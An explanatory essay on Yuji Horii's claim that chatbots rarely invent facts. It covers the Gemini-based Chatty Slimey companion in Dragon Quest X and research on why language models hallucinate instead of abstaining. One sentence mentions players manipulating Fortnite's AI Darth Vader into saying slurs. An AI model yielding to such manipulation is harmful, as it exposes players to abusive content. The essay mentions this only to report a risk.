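# Yuji Horii's claim that AI hardly makes things up any more

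## What Horii said and where he said it

Yuji Horii is a Japanese game designer best known for creating Dragon Quest, a series of role-playing games that turned forty in 2026. In an interview with the Japanese games magazine Famitsu that reached English readers in August of that year, he answered a question about a chatbot (a program that converses in ordinary language) recently added as a character to one of his games. He said that AI is really smart nowadays, which makes it fun, and that it "hardly ever makes things up", whatever he asks. He also recalled, with a laugh, that he had once asked an AI about himself and it had wrongly described him as "a Nintendo employee".

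The English quotations come from GamesRadar+'s *Dragon Quest creator Yuji Horii says AI "hardly ever makes things up"*, published on 25 August 2026. The chatbot in the question was Chatty Slimey, which runs on Google's Gemini and is a companion character in the online game Dragon Quest X.

Horii claimed that chatbots used to invent things and now rarely do. He was making conversation, so it would be unfair to treat his remark as a research finding, but it can still be roughly right or wrong. We need a few terms to say what would make it right.

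### Hallucination and abstention

Gemini and the core of OpenAI's chatbot ChatGPT are large language models, which are programs trained on a great deal of text to predict what comes next. Given the beginning of a passage, such a model computes which words or parts of words are likely to follow, picks one, adds it to the passage and repeats the process. In a chatbot, the user's question is part of that beginning, and the continuation is the answer. This basic loop doesn't check whether the answer is true. It produces true and false sentences in the same way, and they can sound equally confident.

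When a model presents a false statement as fact, researchers call the statement a hallucination. The everyday term is "making things up." False sentences in a story that someone asked the model to write don't count, because they mislead nobody.

Instead of guessing, a model can abstain by answering that it lacks the information. If someone asks a chatbot who employs Yuji Horii, "He runs his own company" is a correct answer, "Nintendo" is a hallucination, and "I don't have reliable information about that" is an abstention. GamesRadar+ described a failure to abstain when it explained that AI often gives users an answer even when it lacks the information for one.

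This makes Horii's sentence less specific than it sounds. A chatbot can stop making things up simply by declining to answer more often. Suppose two chatbots get the same 100 questions. One gets 95 right and 5 wrong, while the other gets 50 right and 5 wrong and declines to answer the remaining 45. Both have made something up five times, so "hardly ever makes things up" fits them equally well, although most people would much rather have the first. Horii presumably had something like the first in mind, since he also says that AI is really smart.

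### From Japanese into English

Horii spoke to Famitsu in Japanese, and GamesRadar+ made its own translation. The site paraphrases the interviewer's question, so there is some doubt about what Horii was answering. In English, his reply begins "Because nowadays AI is really smart, it's fun", which sounds like a response to a "why" question, probably why he wanted a chatbot in the game at all. It is then a little unclear whether the "it" that hardly ever makes things up is AI in general or Slimey in particular. AI in general seems the better reading, because it is the subject of the previous sentence and because the Nintendo story, from "quite some time ago", can't be about a character who had only just arrived.

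Horii may not have said the word "anymore". The translated sentence ends "makes things up [anymore]", and the square brackets mark the word as the translator's addition. With it, Horii is saying that AI has improved as well as describing how it behaves today. The addition seems fair, since "nowadays" and the Nintendo story both contrast the present with a worse past, and Horii goes on to say that AI is "evolving". Still, anyone who quotes the line as a claim about progress is relying partly on the translator.

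GamesRadar+ does not say which Famitsu interview it translated. The most likely candidate is *堀井雄二氏『ドラクエ』の40年を語るスペシャルインタビュー* (2026), a long interview of 9 August in which Horii looks back over forty years of the series, game by game. The dates fit, and two days after the first story the same writer published another that also draws on a Famitsu interview. That story, *Dragon Quest's Yuji Horii realized his JRPG series was a "cultural phenomenon"*, is about the third game and the fans who queued all night for it, which a retrospective would be likely to cover. But Famitsu covers Horii regularly, so the remarks on AI could come from another interview.

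The Japanese wording of those remarks is unconfirmed, and it could change what the claim means. Japanese speakers often say that a chatbot "tells lies" (*uso o tsuku*), and they can use the phrase loosely for ordinary mistakes as well as inventions. If Horii used a phrase like that, he may have meant that AI is now seldom wrong, which is a bigger claim than that it seldom makes things up. The English is about right if he used a narrower expression. It is safest to rely on the translation as it stands and draw no conclusions from the exact verb.

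Horii also had a reason to stress AI's good side. The interviewer had asked about a feature of his own series, one that GamesRadar+ called "divisive", and he was explaining why he had backed it. He went on to say that Slimey, as a conversational partner, lowers the barrier for people who have not talked to an AI before. This doesn't make him insincere, and he had praised chatbots in public well before Slimey went live.

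### Horii, Square Enix and Nintendo

Horii went to school on Awaji Island and moved to Tokyo for university in 1972. He wanted to draw manga, and the publishers were in Tokyo, as he explained in shmuplations' *Yuji Horii* (2000), an English translation of an interview about his career. He worked as a freelance writer for the comics magazine Shonen Jump and then made adventure games, including The Portopia Serial Murder Case, a detective story that Enix published in 1983. Dragon Quest followed three years later. He has worked on every main game in the series since, and on the role-playing game Chrono Trigger. In November 2025 he became the first game designer to receive the Order of the Rising Sun, Gold Rays with Rosette, a Japanese state honour, according to VGC's *Dragon Quest creator Yuji Horii says he'd like to add an AI chatbot*.

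Horii works mostly for himself. He has his own company, Armor Project, and through it he owns Dragon Quest jointly with Square Enix, the publisher that grew out of Enix. A chatbot that described him as a Square Enix employee would therefore also be wrong, though less badly, and many people who follow games would probably make the same mistake. GamesRadar+ describes him as the designer most commonly associated with Square Enix.

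Nintendo is further from the truth, but it is not a random guess. The first Dragon Quest went on sale on 27 May 1986 for the Famicom, Nintendo's home console, which the company sold abroad as the Nintendo Entertainment System. Chrono Trigger came out on the Famicom's successor. The ninth Dragon Quest came out on the handheld Nintendo DS and, seventeen years later, is still only available there. Horii's name often appears near Nintendo's in four decades of writing about him, and a program that continues text by likelihood can slip from "made a famous game for Nintendo's console" to "works for Nintendo". The false answer would sound plausible to anyone who did not already know better.

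The anecdote is weak evidence because Horii left out nearly everything needed to reproduce it. He did not name the product. He mentioned in late 2025 that he used ChatGPT, so that is a natural guess, but he has not connected it with the Nintendo answer. He gave no date beyond "quite some time ago". The exchange probably took place after November 2022, when ChatGPT became the first chatbot of this kind to reach a mass audience. That still leaves a period of more than three years in which the products changed a great deal. He also did not say which language he used for his question. A model may have learned from quite different texts about a Japanese designer in Japanese and in English, and it can do better in one language than in the other.

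The other half of his claim has similar gaps. Horii put no figure on "hardly ever", which could mean one answer in twenty or one in a thousand, and he did not explain how he would know if an answer was made up. In the Nintendo case he needed no reference book because he was the subject. For his usual questions, the translated remarks don't indicate whether he looks anything up afterwards or assumes an answer is right if nothing about it seems wrong.

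### Horii's own use of AI

Horii has at least used ChatGPT himself. He admitted this while talking about it at G-Star, a games convention held in South Korea from 13 to 16 November 2025, according to Zotomayor's *Dragon Quest creator Yuji Horii is interested in finding ways to incorporate AI chatbots*, which is based on Famitsu's coverage. Its advice had impressed him. In the machine translation that VGC printed, he said the chatbot "handles all sorts of consultations in a very logical way". He imagined a mystery game in which the player would catch the culprit by talking the case over with AI subordinates, or would leave the interrogation to an AI and ask it afterwards what the suspect had said. When the interviewer asked if he would like to use such AI in his future games, he said yes.

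Eleven months later he released something close to that idea. On 11 October 2026, about seven weeks after the "hardly ever makes things up" story, Horii posted on the social network X that he had made a small detective game with AI, and that the work had taken "just about 30 minutes". The English wording is from VGC's *The latest game from the creator of Dragon Quest* (2026), which calls the game Interrogation Room Komiya. It is free and runs in a web browser. In the same post Horii looked back to Portopia, for which he had written the story, drawn the pictures and done the programming on his own. Now, he wrote, a person who can neither draw nor program can make "a decent game" alone by giving instructions to an AI. He found this astonishing. (He also warned players not to press the boost button.)

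The player is a police officer who questions Komiya, a 72-year-old former locksmith suspected of breaking into a pawnshop's safe. Komiya sometimes lies. The player has to notice where his statements conflict with the evidence and confront him with the contradictions, as Famitsu's *『ドラクエ』『ポートピア』堀井雄二氏がAIを活用して作ってみたゲーム『取調室の小宮』が無料公開* (2026) describes. The game scores how shaken and how hostile he is. The more shaken he is, the more easily he breaks, and if his hostility reaches 100, he stops talking. The final grade depends on how many lies the player has exposed.

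Horii does not say in his post which AI he used. *『ポートピア連続殺人事件』堀井雄二氏がAIを用いて制作した推理ゲーム『取調室の小宮』が無料公開* (蚊取, 2026), a news item on the Japanese site Denfaminicogamer, links to the game on the website of Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, which suggests that he built it there. If so, he has used at least two companies' chatbots, Claude and ChatGPT, besides being involved with the Gemini-based Slimey.

Horii's experience with what is called AI began long before chatbots. The fourth Dragon Quest, from 1990, let players give their companions general instructions and left the choice of each action to the program. The series is credited with one of the first AI systems in games, according to GamesRadar+. This older kind of AI chose moves in a fight and made no statements about the world, so it could not hallucinate. In 2023 Square Enix released a language-based AI version of Horii's early game Portopia, and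 players fiercely attacked its quality, according to Gamereactor's *Yuji Horii believes now would be an ideal time to experiment with AI*. Having seen both, he has good grounds for saying that the technology has come a long way.

It is less clear whether he has good grounds for saying that AI rarely invents facts, because the uses he has described barely test this. Advice often has no single correct answer to check it against. The detective game is fiction, and Komiya's lies are deliberate. The game does test consistency to some extent, because an unplanned contradiction in the testimony would send players after a false clue, and Horii, who has written mysteries for over forty years, would be well placed to spot it. But a consistent story need not contain any true statements about the world. In these interviews and posts, Horii describes asking an AI only one purely factual question, the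 one about himself, and it got the answer wrong.

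## Chatty Slimey, the chatbot he was asked about

Chatty Slimey is a small blue slime in a jester's hat who talks to people while they play Dragon Quest X, a multiplayer online game that has run almost exclusively in Japan since 2012. New players must find their way through fourteen years of accumulated content, among players who mostly know it already. Takashi Anzai, the head of development, told the newspaper Sankei that with Slimey "new players won't feel lonely wondering where to start playing". The English is a machine translation published in PC Gamer's *That Dragon Quest MMO still isn't coming to the west*.

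### From question to answer

A player can type to Slimey in the game's chat or speak to it. The system also analyses the player's progress, screenshots, the items the character owns and other factors, according to Automaton's *Dragon Quest creator wants AI game characters to feel like real "friends"* (2026).

Chatty Slimey works only if Dragon Quest X connects to Google Cloud, Google's rented computing service, Glagowski reported on Nintendo Wire. So Gemini presumably runs on Google's machines and not on the player's console or PC. Gemini can take images and sound as input as well as text. It probably receives a question like "What should I do next?" together with a picture of the screen and some record of what the player has done and owns.

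The game handles spoken conversation through Gemini Live, Google's system for talking with Gemini in real time. The reply comes as both text and a generated voice, and might be advice about which part of the game to try next or which equipment to wear.

Slimey can also speak first. It may comment when the player beats a strong enemy, finds a rare item or changes outfit, according to The Famicast's *Dragon Quest X Online Introducing Gemini Powered Assistant* (2026). It isn't clear what triggers these remarks. The game's program tracks exactly when a monster dies and could notify the model. Alternatively, the model could detect this from the screen image, which would be less reliable because models sometimes misread pictures.

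The system may also remember earlier sessions. Jack Buser, who runs the games business at Google Cloud, wrote in a company blog post that Slimey "builds a personal, evolving relationship with the player based on their shared journey". Plunkett (2026) quotes the line to mock it in *Is This All You Can Conjure*. Taken literally, Buser's line means the system stores something about each player and gives it to the model later, but he doesn't say what it stores.

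### Game data and memory

Grounding means giving a model documents, search results or game data to answer from. Without it, the model has to rely on memory, meaning what it retained from training. A question it must answer from memory is called a closed-book question. Slimey's game data should make some of its answers more reliable, but not all of its answers about the game.

If a player asks which of two swords is stronger, both swords are in the inventory, presumably with their attack values, so the model only has to compare two numbers it has been given. Telling the player where to go next is harder. The progress record may show which quests the player has finished, but the answer also depends on which quest follows and where it starts. If the player asks how to beat a boss, a screenshot can show the boss and how badly the fight is going, but it won't usually show the boss's weaknesses.

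Square Enix could cover these cases by giving the model reference material, such as a list of quests or a table of monsters. This would be an obvious step, since the company owns the data, but the public descriptions of Slimey don't mention it. If the model has no such material, it relies on memory for much of what a lost player would want to know.

A model's memory is unreliable for Dragon Quest X because the game has changed with every update, and the guides the model learned from may now be out of date. The latest expansion went on sale on 25 June 2026. A model whose training data stops before then has probably never seen a guide to the expansion's quests, but it can still answer a question about them with the name of a plausible town.

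Players may also talk to Slimey about things outside the game, where the game data can't keep its answers accurate. If someone asked who employs Yuji Horii, the game data wouldn't stop Slimey from wrongly answering "Nintendo". A web search might, but neither company appears to have said whether Slimey can run one. Many of these conversations will involve few facts, because a player who is nervous about an exam mostly wants sympathy. Questions about health or money do depend on facts, and wrong answers can be harder to notice. A player who gets bad directions in the game finds out on reaching the wrong town, but may never find out that advice about a medicine was wrong.

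Square Enix and Google do not appear to have explained publicly how they keep Slimey from giving false answers. Smith (2026) comes closest to an explanation in *Square Enix just turned Dragon Quest's Slime into a live Gemini AI*, writing that the companies stress privacy and "safety layers" around the conversations, but he quotes neither company on this. The phrase usually refers to filters against offensive or dangerous content, which would block a slur but not a wrong quest location. Smith also lists hallucinations among the risks.

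The press coverage of Slimey doesn't quote any player who received wrong advice from it, either. I wouldn't read much into that.

Chatty Slimey's error rate is unknown. The English-language articles are largely about its announcement, and the people who tried the chatbot were in Japan and would mostly have complained in Japanese.

### Announcement, trial and release

Square Enix and Google Cloud presented Slimey at a joint press briefing on 18 March 2026, which Pineda covered for Anime News Network in *Dragon Quest X Game to Add AI Companion Character*. Game8's *Dragon Quest X Teams With Google for Chatty Slimey AI Chatbot* reports that players heard about it three days later at the Dragon Quest X Spring Festival. Square Enix took applications for a closed beta, a trial limited to selected players, until 30 March. The trial had taken place by the time Automaton wrote about Slimey in April,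 but there was still no launch date.

The 25 June expansion, Lost Children of Time and Space, opens the last chapter of the game's main story. Famitsu gave the date in its preview, *【ドラクエ10】最新情報。冒険の舞台はユーマグラム。メインストーリー最終章がついに始まる！* (2026). GamesRadar+ treats Slimey as part of that expansion and describes it as recently added.

Two other accounts from the same summer don't fit this well. On 29 July, more than a month after the expansion came out, Christian (2026) wrote in *KI wird von Fans kritisch beäugt*, on the German site JPGames, that Gemini would "soon" support the series, including in Dragon Quest X. He may just have been repeating wording from the spring. Buser's blog post, which Plunkett came across in the week of 25 August, is harder to explain, because Buser should know whether his own customer's product is out. He wrote that Square Enix "is integrating" Slimey, but that another studio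 in the same list "launched" its game this summer.

Square Enix may have released Slimey gradually, or only to some players, in which case both descriptions could be fair. The release date can't be confirmed without a dated notice from the company. Even on the earliest date, Slimey had been public for only two months when Horii's remarks appeared in English, so his "hardly ever" can't rest on a long record of Slimey talking to players. It is probably based more on the other chatbots he has used.

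### What Horii wanted from it

Horii explained his reasons in April at Google Cloud Next, Google's conference in Las Vegas. He said AI is "not just a convenient tool, but a friend to each individual player". When he made the first Dragon Quest, he wanted the townspeople to sound as much like real people as possible, and now a character can reply. But he thought simply replacing the townspeople with AI wouldn't be fun, so he chose a companion who travels with the player.

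He also thinks people are embarrassed to treat an ordinary chatbot as a friend, and that a game character makes it easier. He likes the idea that Slimey can listen to people's worries with empathy. Automaton, citing the Japanese business magazine Toyo Keizai, reports that he hopes such characters will teach beginners how to play, spread to other series and remain friends with players who have left the game. At the March briefing he had also imagined AI characters who help players in fights, similar to what the companions in the fourth game did in 1990.

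Most of this doesn't depend much on factual accuracy, since people put up with friends who get things wrong. But Anzai's purpose does, because a guide who sends newcomers to the wrong place is worse than no guide. Horii's assurance that AI hardly ever makes things up therefore matters more for Anzai's version of Slimey than for Horii's, at least until players start bringing Slimey worries that call for factual advice.

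Glagowski also attributes a much bolder prediction to Horii, that within three to five years AI will have transformed every game, but it probably isn't his. PC Gamer, drawing on the same Sankei report, attributes it to Buser, as does Smith. It also sounds like Buser, who a week before the briefing called the current change in the industry its most transformative since the move from 2D to 3D graphics (*A new era of gaming*, 2026). Sankei's original wording would settle who made the prediction, but for now the prediction shouldn't count as evidence of what Horii believes.

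### Objections

Many fans disliked the idea from the start. ScreenHub's *Dragon Quest creator hopes players treat in-game AI companions as 'friends'* reports that some called Slimey "AI slop" and asked Square Enix to drop it, while others hoped it would at least be optional. Their main complaint was that the chatbot degrades a series built on human craft, including the drawings of the late Akira Toriyama. ScreenHub describes the fans as seemingly united against generative AI, but it quotes only one post, with hundreds of likes, which is weak evidence for a series this popular. Christian found a more mixed response to a later Gemini promotion. Some people looked forward to it, and others objected to AI's environmental cost.

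Critics in the press had other worries. Plunkett counts Slimey among three "minor, annoying and deeply unpopular gimmicks" and asks why years of investment in AI have produced nothing better. PC Gamer was more concerned that players could manipulate the chatbot, as they did in 2025 when the online game Fortnite added an AI version of Darth Vader and players soon got him to say slurs. The site also thought that problems could arise once players become emotionally attached to a chatbot, and Horii more or less hopes they will.

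These are objections to having the chatbot at all, or to what players might make it say. Hardly anyone complained that Slimey would give wrong answers. So the hostile reception isn't evidence for or against Horii's claim about accuracy.

Other well-known designers are more cautious than Horii. Masahiro Sakurai, who created Kirby and Super Smash Bros., said in November 2026 that he does not use generative AI for now, even to bounce ideas off, and that it must not become a way of exploiting anyone. But Famitsu reported that he also fears developers who refuse it outright will fall behind, because games have become so hard to make.

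### Square Enix and Google

Google is Square Enix's supplier for Slimey. The two companies had already worked together on Dragon Quest Walk, a phone game played by walking around outdoors, which has used Google's map data since it launched in September 2019. The game passed ten million downloads in a little over two months, according to *圧倒的な地図精度と充実した POI データがドラゴンクエストウォークの世界観を豊かに拡げる* (2020), an interview with the developers on Google's own blog.

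Google Cloud sells computing power and access to Gemini to game studios, and a famous series makes a good advertisement. Buser's August post used Slimey as one of three examples of what AI can do for players. Google also ran a promotion called Gemini Quest in Tokyo from 30 July to 9 August 2026, as ケータイ Watch's *40周年の"ドラクエ"がGeminiとコラボ、リアルイベント「ジェミニクエスト」開催* (2026) announced. Visitors to Shibuya and Harajuku used the Gemini app on their phones to free captured monsters and defeat the Dragonlord, the villain of the first game. They could also have Gemini generate pictures of themselves casting the series' spells, according to Famitsu's *『ドラクエ』Googleの生成AI"Gemini"でメラゾーマやマダンテを唱える自分の姿を生成* (2026).

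The coverage gives no financial terms. Glagowski describes the Slimey agreement as partly a research project, so it may not be an ordinary sale.

Horii co-owns the series that Google is helping to promote, and he described his hopes for Slimey at a Google conference. This is relevant when weighing his praise of AI, but it doesn't show why he gave it. In November 2025, four months before the partnership became public, he had praised ChatGPT, which belongs to one of Google's main competitors.

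## How a chatbot can give a person the wrong employer

The chatbot that called Horii a Nintendo employee is unknown, so any explanation of the mistake has to be a reconstruction. A chatbot that answers a question about his employer is in effect completing the sentence "Yuji Horii works for..."

### Where "Nintendo" comes from

A language model acquires most of its knowledge in pretraining, the first stage of training. When the model gives the actual next word of a text a low probability, the training procedure adjusts the model's internal numbers to make that word more likely next time. The training text has no labels showing which sentences are true.

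Many texts mention Horii alongside Nintendo, but probably far fewer name his employer, so a model can connect the two names strongly without learning how they are related. Suppose, as a made-up example, that after "Yuji Horii works for" a model gives "Nintendo" a probability of 30%, "Square Enix" 25% and "his own company" 15%, and spreads the rest over many other continuations. It would answer "Nintendo" more often than anything else, even if its training text included the right answer many times.

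A different problem arises when a model guesses about a fact that rarely appeared in its training data. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 for the birthday of Adam Kalai, the paper's first author, and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but his birthday is in autumn. The model's training gave it little basis for choosing one date over another, so its answer kept changing.

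A strong false association would produce the same wrong answer each time, so asking the chatbot again could easily miss the "Nintendo" error, although it would expose the birthday guess. Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026) make the general point in *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* that consistent errors can escape detection methods that compare several answers.

Kazei (2026), in *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, put 784 questions to Qwen3-1.7B, a very small model, and found many errors on facts that were probably in its training text. The model failed on about two thirds of the obscure questions about events before its training data ended. For example, it confidently named the wrong man as the Best Actor winner at the 1968 Oscars (it was Rod Steiger). Across all 296 questions about that period, well-known and obscure, it gave 156 wrong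 answers and never abstained. All 147 of its abstentions were on questions about later events. Commercial chatbots are much larger and do better, but Horii's case is similar in that the chatbot gave a wrong answer about a fact on the public record instead of abstaining.

There is also a duller possibility. Some web pages may have called Horii a Nintendo developer, and the model may have repeated them.

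### Why error-free text still leads to errors

Bad sources can't fully explain hallucination. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), the version of the preprint that Nature published in April, proves that pretraining pushes a model towards false statements even if every sentence it learns from is true.

The proof compares writing statements with judging them. Imagine a test in which half the statements are true ones from the training text and half are errors picked at random, and the task is to tell them apart. Any language model can take this test. Its answer is "true" if it gives a statement a probability above a fixed threshold (1 divided by the number of possible errors) and "false" otherwise. The theorem then sets a minimum for the share of errors in what the model writes:

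share of errors written ≥ 2 × share of test mistakes − (number of true statements ÷ number of false ones) − δ

Here δ (delta) measures miscalibration, the gap between how much probability the model gives to the statements above the threshold and how often those statements occur in the training text. Ordinary pretraining keeps δ small, because a model with a large δ could predict the text better by scaling those probabilities up or down.

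If the model accepts a false statement as true in the test, it gives that statement a fairly high probability, so it will also write it fairly often. Rejecting true statements also leads to errors, though less obviously. Suppose rejected truths make up 10% of the training text. About 10% of what a well-calibrated model writes will then be statements it rates as unlikely. Most of those statements are false, since a person has one birthday and 364 dates that are not their birthday. So nearly all of that 10% will be errors. The formula has a 2 in it because true statements are only half of the test.

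A model that answered "I don't know" to everything would make no errors, but it would be useless at predicting text, which is what pretraining optimises. Kalai and colleagues show that adding plenty of "I don't know" to the training text doesn't solve the problem either.

For facts that follow no pattern, the theory also gives a rough estimate of the error rate. It uses Alan Turing's method for estimating how much a sample has missed. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear there exactly once, there is roughly a 20% chance that the next birthday will be one that was not in the training text. The model can only guess that date, and will almost always be wrong. A pretrained model should therefore hallucinate on at least about 20% of birthdays.

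The exact bound can be well below 20%, because it subtracts several terms, including (35 + 6 ln N) ÷ √N, where N is the number of training examples. That term lowers the bound by nearly 12 percentage points with a million examples, but by only about 1.5 with a hundred million.

This result doesn't explain the Nintendo answer very well. Horii's employment is probably a fact that appears more than once, and the bound drops to zero for facts that all appear repeatedly. Kalai and colleagues discuss a similar difficulty with references to books and articles, which chatbots are notorious for inventing even though people mention publications again and again. They suggest this happens because a neural network stores titles less reliably than a database would.

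They illustrate the effect of a poor model with an old-fashioned one that predicts each word from only the previous two. After "She lost it and was completely out of", it can't determine whether "her mind" or "his mind" should follow, because "She" is too far back. If half the sentences start with "She" and half with "He", it must get at least half of them wrong, however much text it is trained on. Modern models are much less limited. But one that represents "made games for Nintendo's console" and "made games at Nintendo" in nearly the same way could confuse them even after training on the truth many times. This seems the most likely explanation for Horii's anecdote, though the theory doesn't predict how common such confusions are.

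The theory's definition of a fact can also differ from the everyday one. *Innovation* (2026) explains that in an earlier framework by Kalai and Santosh Vempala, a fact is whatever the source documents contain. If those documents included a page calling Horii a Nintendo employee, a model that repeated the claim would not count as hallucinating, even though the claim is false.

### Why a chatbot guesses instead of abstaining

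Developers train a model further after pretraining, partly to stop it from stating falsehoods. Hallucination is avoidable at this stage. Kalai and colleagues point out in the preprint that a program would never hallucinate if it looked up answers in a fixed list, did sums with a calculator and otherwise said "I don't know". They think chatbots still guess largely because the usual tests reward guessing.

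Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". Suppose a model is 30% sure the answer is "Nintendo" and less sure of everything else. Guessing "Nintendo" scores 0.3 points on average, while "I don't know" scores 0. Guessing would still score higher on average if the model were only 1% sure.

Kalai and colleagues propose that tests state a penalty for wrong answers. If the model should answer only when it is more than t sure, the penalty is t/(1 − t), which makes answering and abstaining worth the same when the model is exactly t sure. With t = 0.75, a wrong answer loses 0.75 ÷ 0.25 = 3 points. (The preprint's worked example has 2, which is a slip.) The guess now has an expected score of 0.3 − 0.7 × 3 = −1.8 points, so abstaining is better. A model that is 80% sure would expect 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2 points and should answer.

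But the penalty works only as well as the model's confidence matches its accuracy. If a strong association with Nintendo led the model to assign that answer a 90% probability, the expected score for giving it would be 0.9 − 0.1 × 3 = 0.6 points, and the model would still give the wrong answer. Penalties do much less to prevent mistakes made with near-certainty than to discourage doubtful guesses, unless training with them also corrects the model's confidence.

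Test scores had already affected the chatbot by the time Horii asked it about himself, because developers use them to choose training data, methods and finished models. Of ten influential tests that Kalai and colleagues examined, nine gave no credit for "I don't know", and the tenth gave only a little.

They also compared two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. The older model, o4-mini, answered 20.6% correctly and 76.8% wrongly. GPT-5-mini answered 16.0% correctly and 20.8% wrongly, and abstained on the rest. O4-mini was more accurate, but if each correct answer earned a point and each wrong answer lost a point, GPT-5-mini would score much higher, with −4.8 points per hundred questions against −56.2.

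Another experiment tested whether ordinary marking discourages a method that reduces hallucination. The researchers had each of four models answer every SimpleQA question twice and check whether its two answers agreed. If they didn't, the system abstained. The check reduced errors in all four models, but it also lowered their accuracy. When the instructions explained how the marking would treat errors and abstentions, the check raised the scores instead.

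| Model | Accuracy, no check | Accuracy, with check | Score with stated penalty of 1, no check | Score with stated penalty of 1, with check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 | 0.61 | 0.46 | 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 | 0.42 | 0.18 | 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 | 0.36 | 0.22 | 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 | 0.34 | 0.14 | 0.17 |

This is good evidence that a developer who cares only about accuracy has a reason to reject the check, but weaker evidence that accuracy tests caused chatbots to guess. To show that, someone would have to train otherwise identical models under different marking schemes and compare them.

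### How much the incentives explain

Arithmetic shows that abstaining can't be the best strategy when it never earns a point. The theorems about pretraining are also proved, under their assumptions. How far either explains a particular chatbot's behaviour is an empirical question. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, a talk about the preprint he co-wrote, Vempala called the work "entirely theoretical", though the Nature version has since added the experiment with four models. OpenAI's own summary, *Why language models hallucinate*, says that tests "do not directly cause hallucinations" but encourage guessing.

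One objection to the incentive account is that models guess too much even when told the penalty for a wrong answer. When the stated penalty was 3 or 9 points, all four models in the SimpleQA experiment scored below zero without the check, so they would have done better by abstaining on every question. A defender of the account can reply that training had already rewarded these models for guessing, and that a sentence in the instructions can't undo that.

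Terven and colleagues tried changing the training itself, using a marking scheme equivalent to the one above to train Qwen3-14B, a mid-sized model, in four variants with three runs each. None of the changes they compared brought a consistent improvement. They had more success with a separately trained component that decided whether to release the model's answers. On one set of trivia questions, the system with this component answered 30.9% of the questions and got 14.5% of those wrong, compared with 20.2% and 23.0% with a simpler confidence filter. On a second set, it would still have scored better by never answering.

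This is only weak evidence against the incentive account, because each training run used just 504 questions, far fewer than a commercial developer would use. But it suggests that the right incentive won't automatically make a model abstain well, because the model also has to learn which of its answers to doubt.

A more practical objection is that people rarely tell a chatbot how sure it should be before it answers, and Kalai and colleagues accept that tests without stated penalties are closer to ordinary use. Someone curious about a game designer may prefer a decent guess to "I don't know", but the same person would want more caution on a medical question. A single marking scheme can't reflect both preferences unless the question makes the stakes clear.

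### A familiar name can switch off "I don't know"

Some researchers look for the causes of hallucination inside the model. Their experiments suggest why a chatbot might answer a question about Horii even when it lacks the relevant fact.

In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) searched for internal signals of whether a model recognises a name. They asked two sizes of Google's Gemma 2 about basketball players, films, songs and cities. They counted a name as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and as unknown if it got everything wrong. Some signals were active almost only for known names and others almost only for unknown ones.

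The researchers then altered these signals while the model was answering. When they strengthened the "unknown" signal, the smaller Gemma refused to answer almost all of 100 questions about unknown names, and even one about a famous basketball player. Strengthening the "known" signal had a smaller effect on average, but it made the model invent details about Wilson Brown, a player who doesn't exist. Without the change, the model had declined to answer. The larger Gemma and Meta's Llama 3.1 8B showed similar but weaker effects.

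Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes a related mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of the company's smaller models. The model declines to answer by default. A question about the basketball player Michael Jordan activates signals for a known name, which suppress that default so that the model answers. When asked which sport the unknown Michael Batkin plays, it declines to answer. When the researchers artificially activated the "known answer" signals, it answered that Batkin plays chess.

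The same thing can happen without any interference. When asked to name a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, Claude 3.5 Haiku named a famous paper in his field that he did not write. The signals for a known name were active, though more weakly than for Jordan. When the researchers suppressed them strongly enough, the model declined to answer.

This is the closest parallel to Horii's anecdote. Most large models would recognize the name "Yuji Horii", which could be enough to switch off the default. If the model had not reliably learned who employs him, it would then name a company that fitted everything else it had learned about him.

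The parallel relies on a few questions put to one model. Anthropic warns that its method captures only a fraction of the computation, even for short questions. The researchers also had to strengthen some signals far beyond their normal level to get clear effects, and strengthening the "unknown name" signal wasn't enough to make the model refuse the question about Jordan. Nobody has confirmed that the chatbot Horii used had a default like this.

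### Signals that come too late

A model may also answer despite having a usable internal warning. In *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) studied this in ten models with 3 to 14 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). They mixed answerable questions with ones that had no definite answer or lacked necessary information. Just before a model produced its first word, they compared its strongest tendency to begin an answer with its strongest tendency to begin an abstention. The stronger tendency matched what the model then did in 97.6% of cases.

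On average, the models leaned towards answering 27% of the unanswerable questions, although their internal signals distinguished these from answerable questions much better than chance. The researchers traced the decision whether to answer to a small set of components, typically about 5% of each model's total. Components that favour answering tend to act in earlier layers (the successive stages of the computation) than those that favour abstaining. By the time the later components act, the push towards answering is often too strong to overcome.

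To test this, the researchers removed or strengthened these components. Removing the ones that favour abstention switched 17.1% of decisions from abstaining to answering, and 7.8% from answering to abstaining. Strengthening them up to threefold cut wrongful answers to unanswerable questions from 29.6% to 19.7%, but raised wrongful abstentions on answerable ones from 32.0% to 41.5%. Even strengthening them a thousandfold didn't eliminate the wrongful answers. By contrast, making the components that favour answering ten times stronger nearly eliminated wrongful abstentions.

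Surprisingly, removing the answer-favouring components also made the models answer more often, and made them worse at telling which questions were answerable. So these components do more than simply push the models to answer.

Nguyen and colleagues exclude wrong answers to answerable questions from their study. "Who employs Yuji Horii?" has an answer, so their study does not cover the Nintendo mistake. Their circuit could still be involved if the model had failed to learn the answer, but they did not investigate that.

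*Perfect Detection, Failed Control* (Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar gap in the smaller Gemma 2. The researchers could use the model's internal state to perfectly separate questions about invented places and people from questions about real ones. But the signal they used was almost unrelated to the one that produces a refusal. Strengthening one version of the detection signal reduced made-up answers from about 70% to 40%, while strengthening another version increased them.

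The two signals were just as far apart before the model's later training as after it. This is evidence against blaming everything on the later stages, where test scores have most influence. The evidence is weak, though, because Galeone and colleagues also found that the distance between two such signals doesn't predict how easily anyone can change a model's behaviour.

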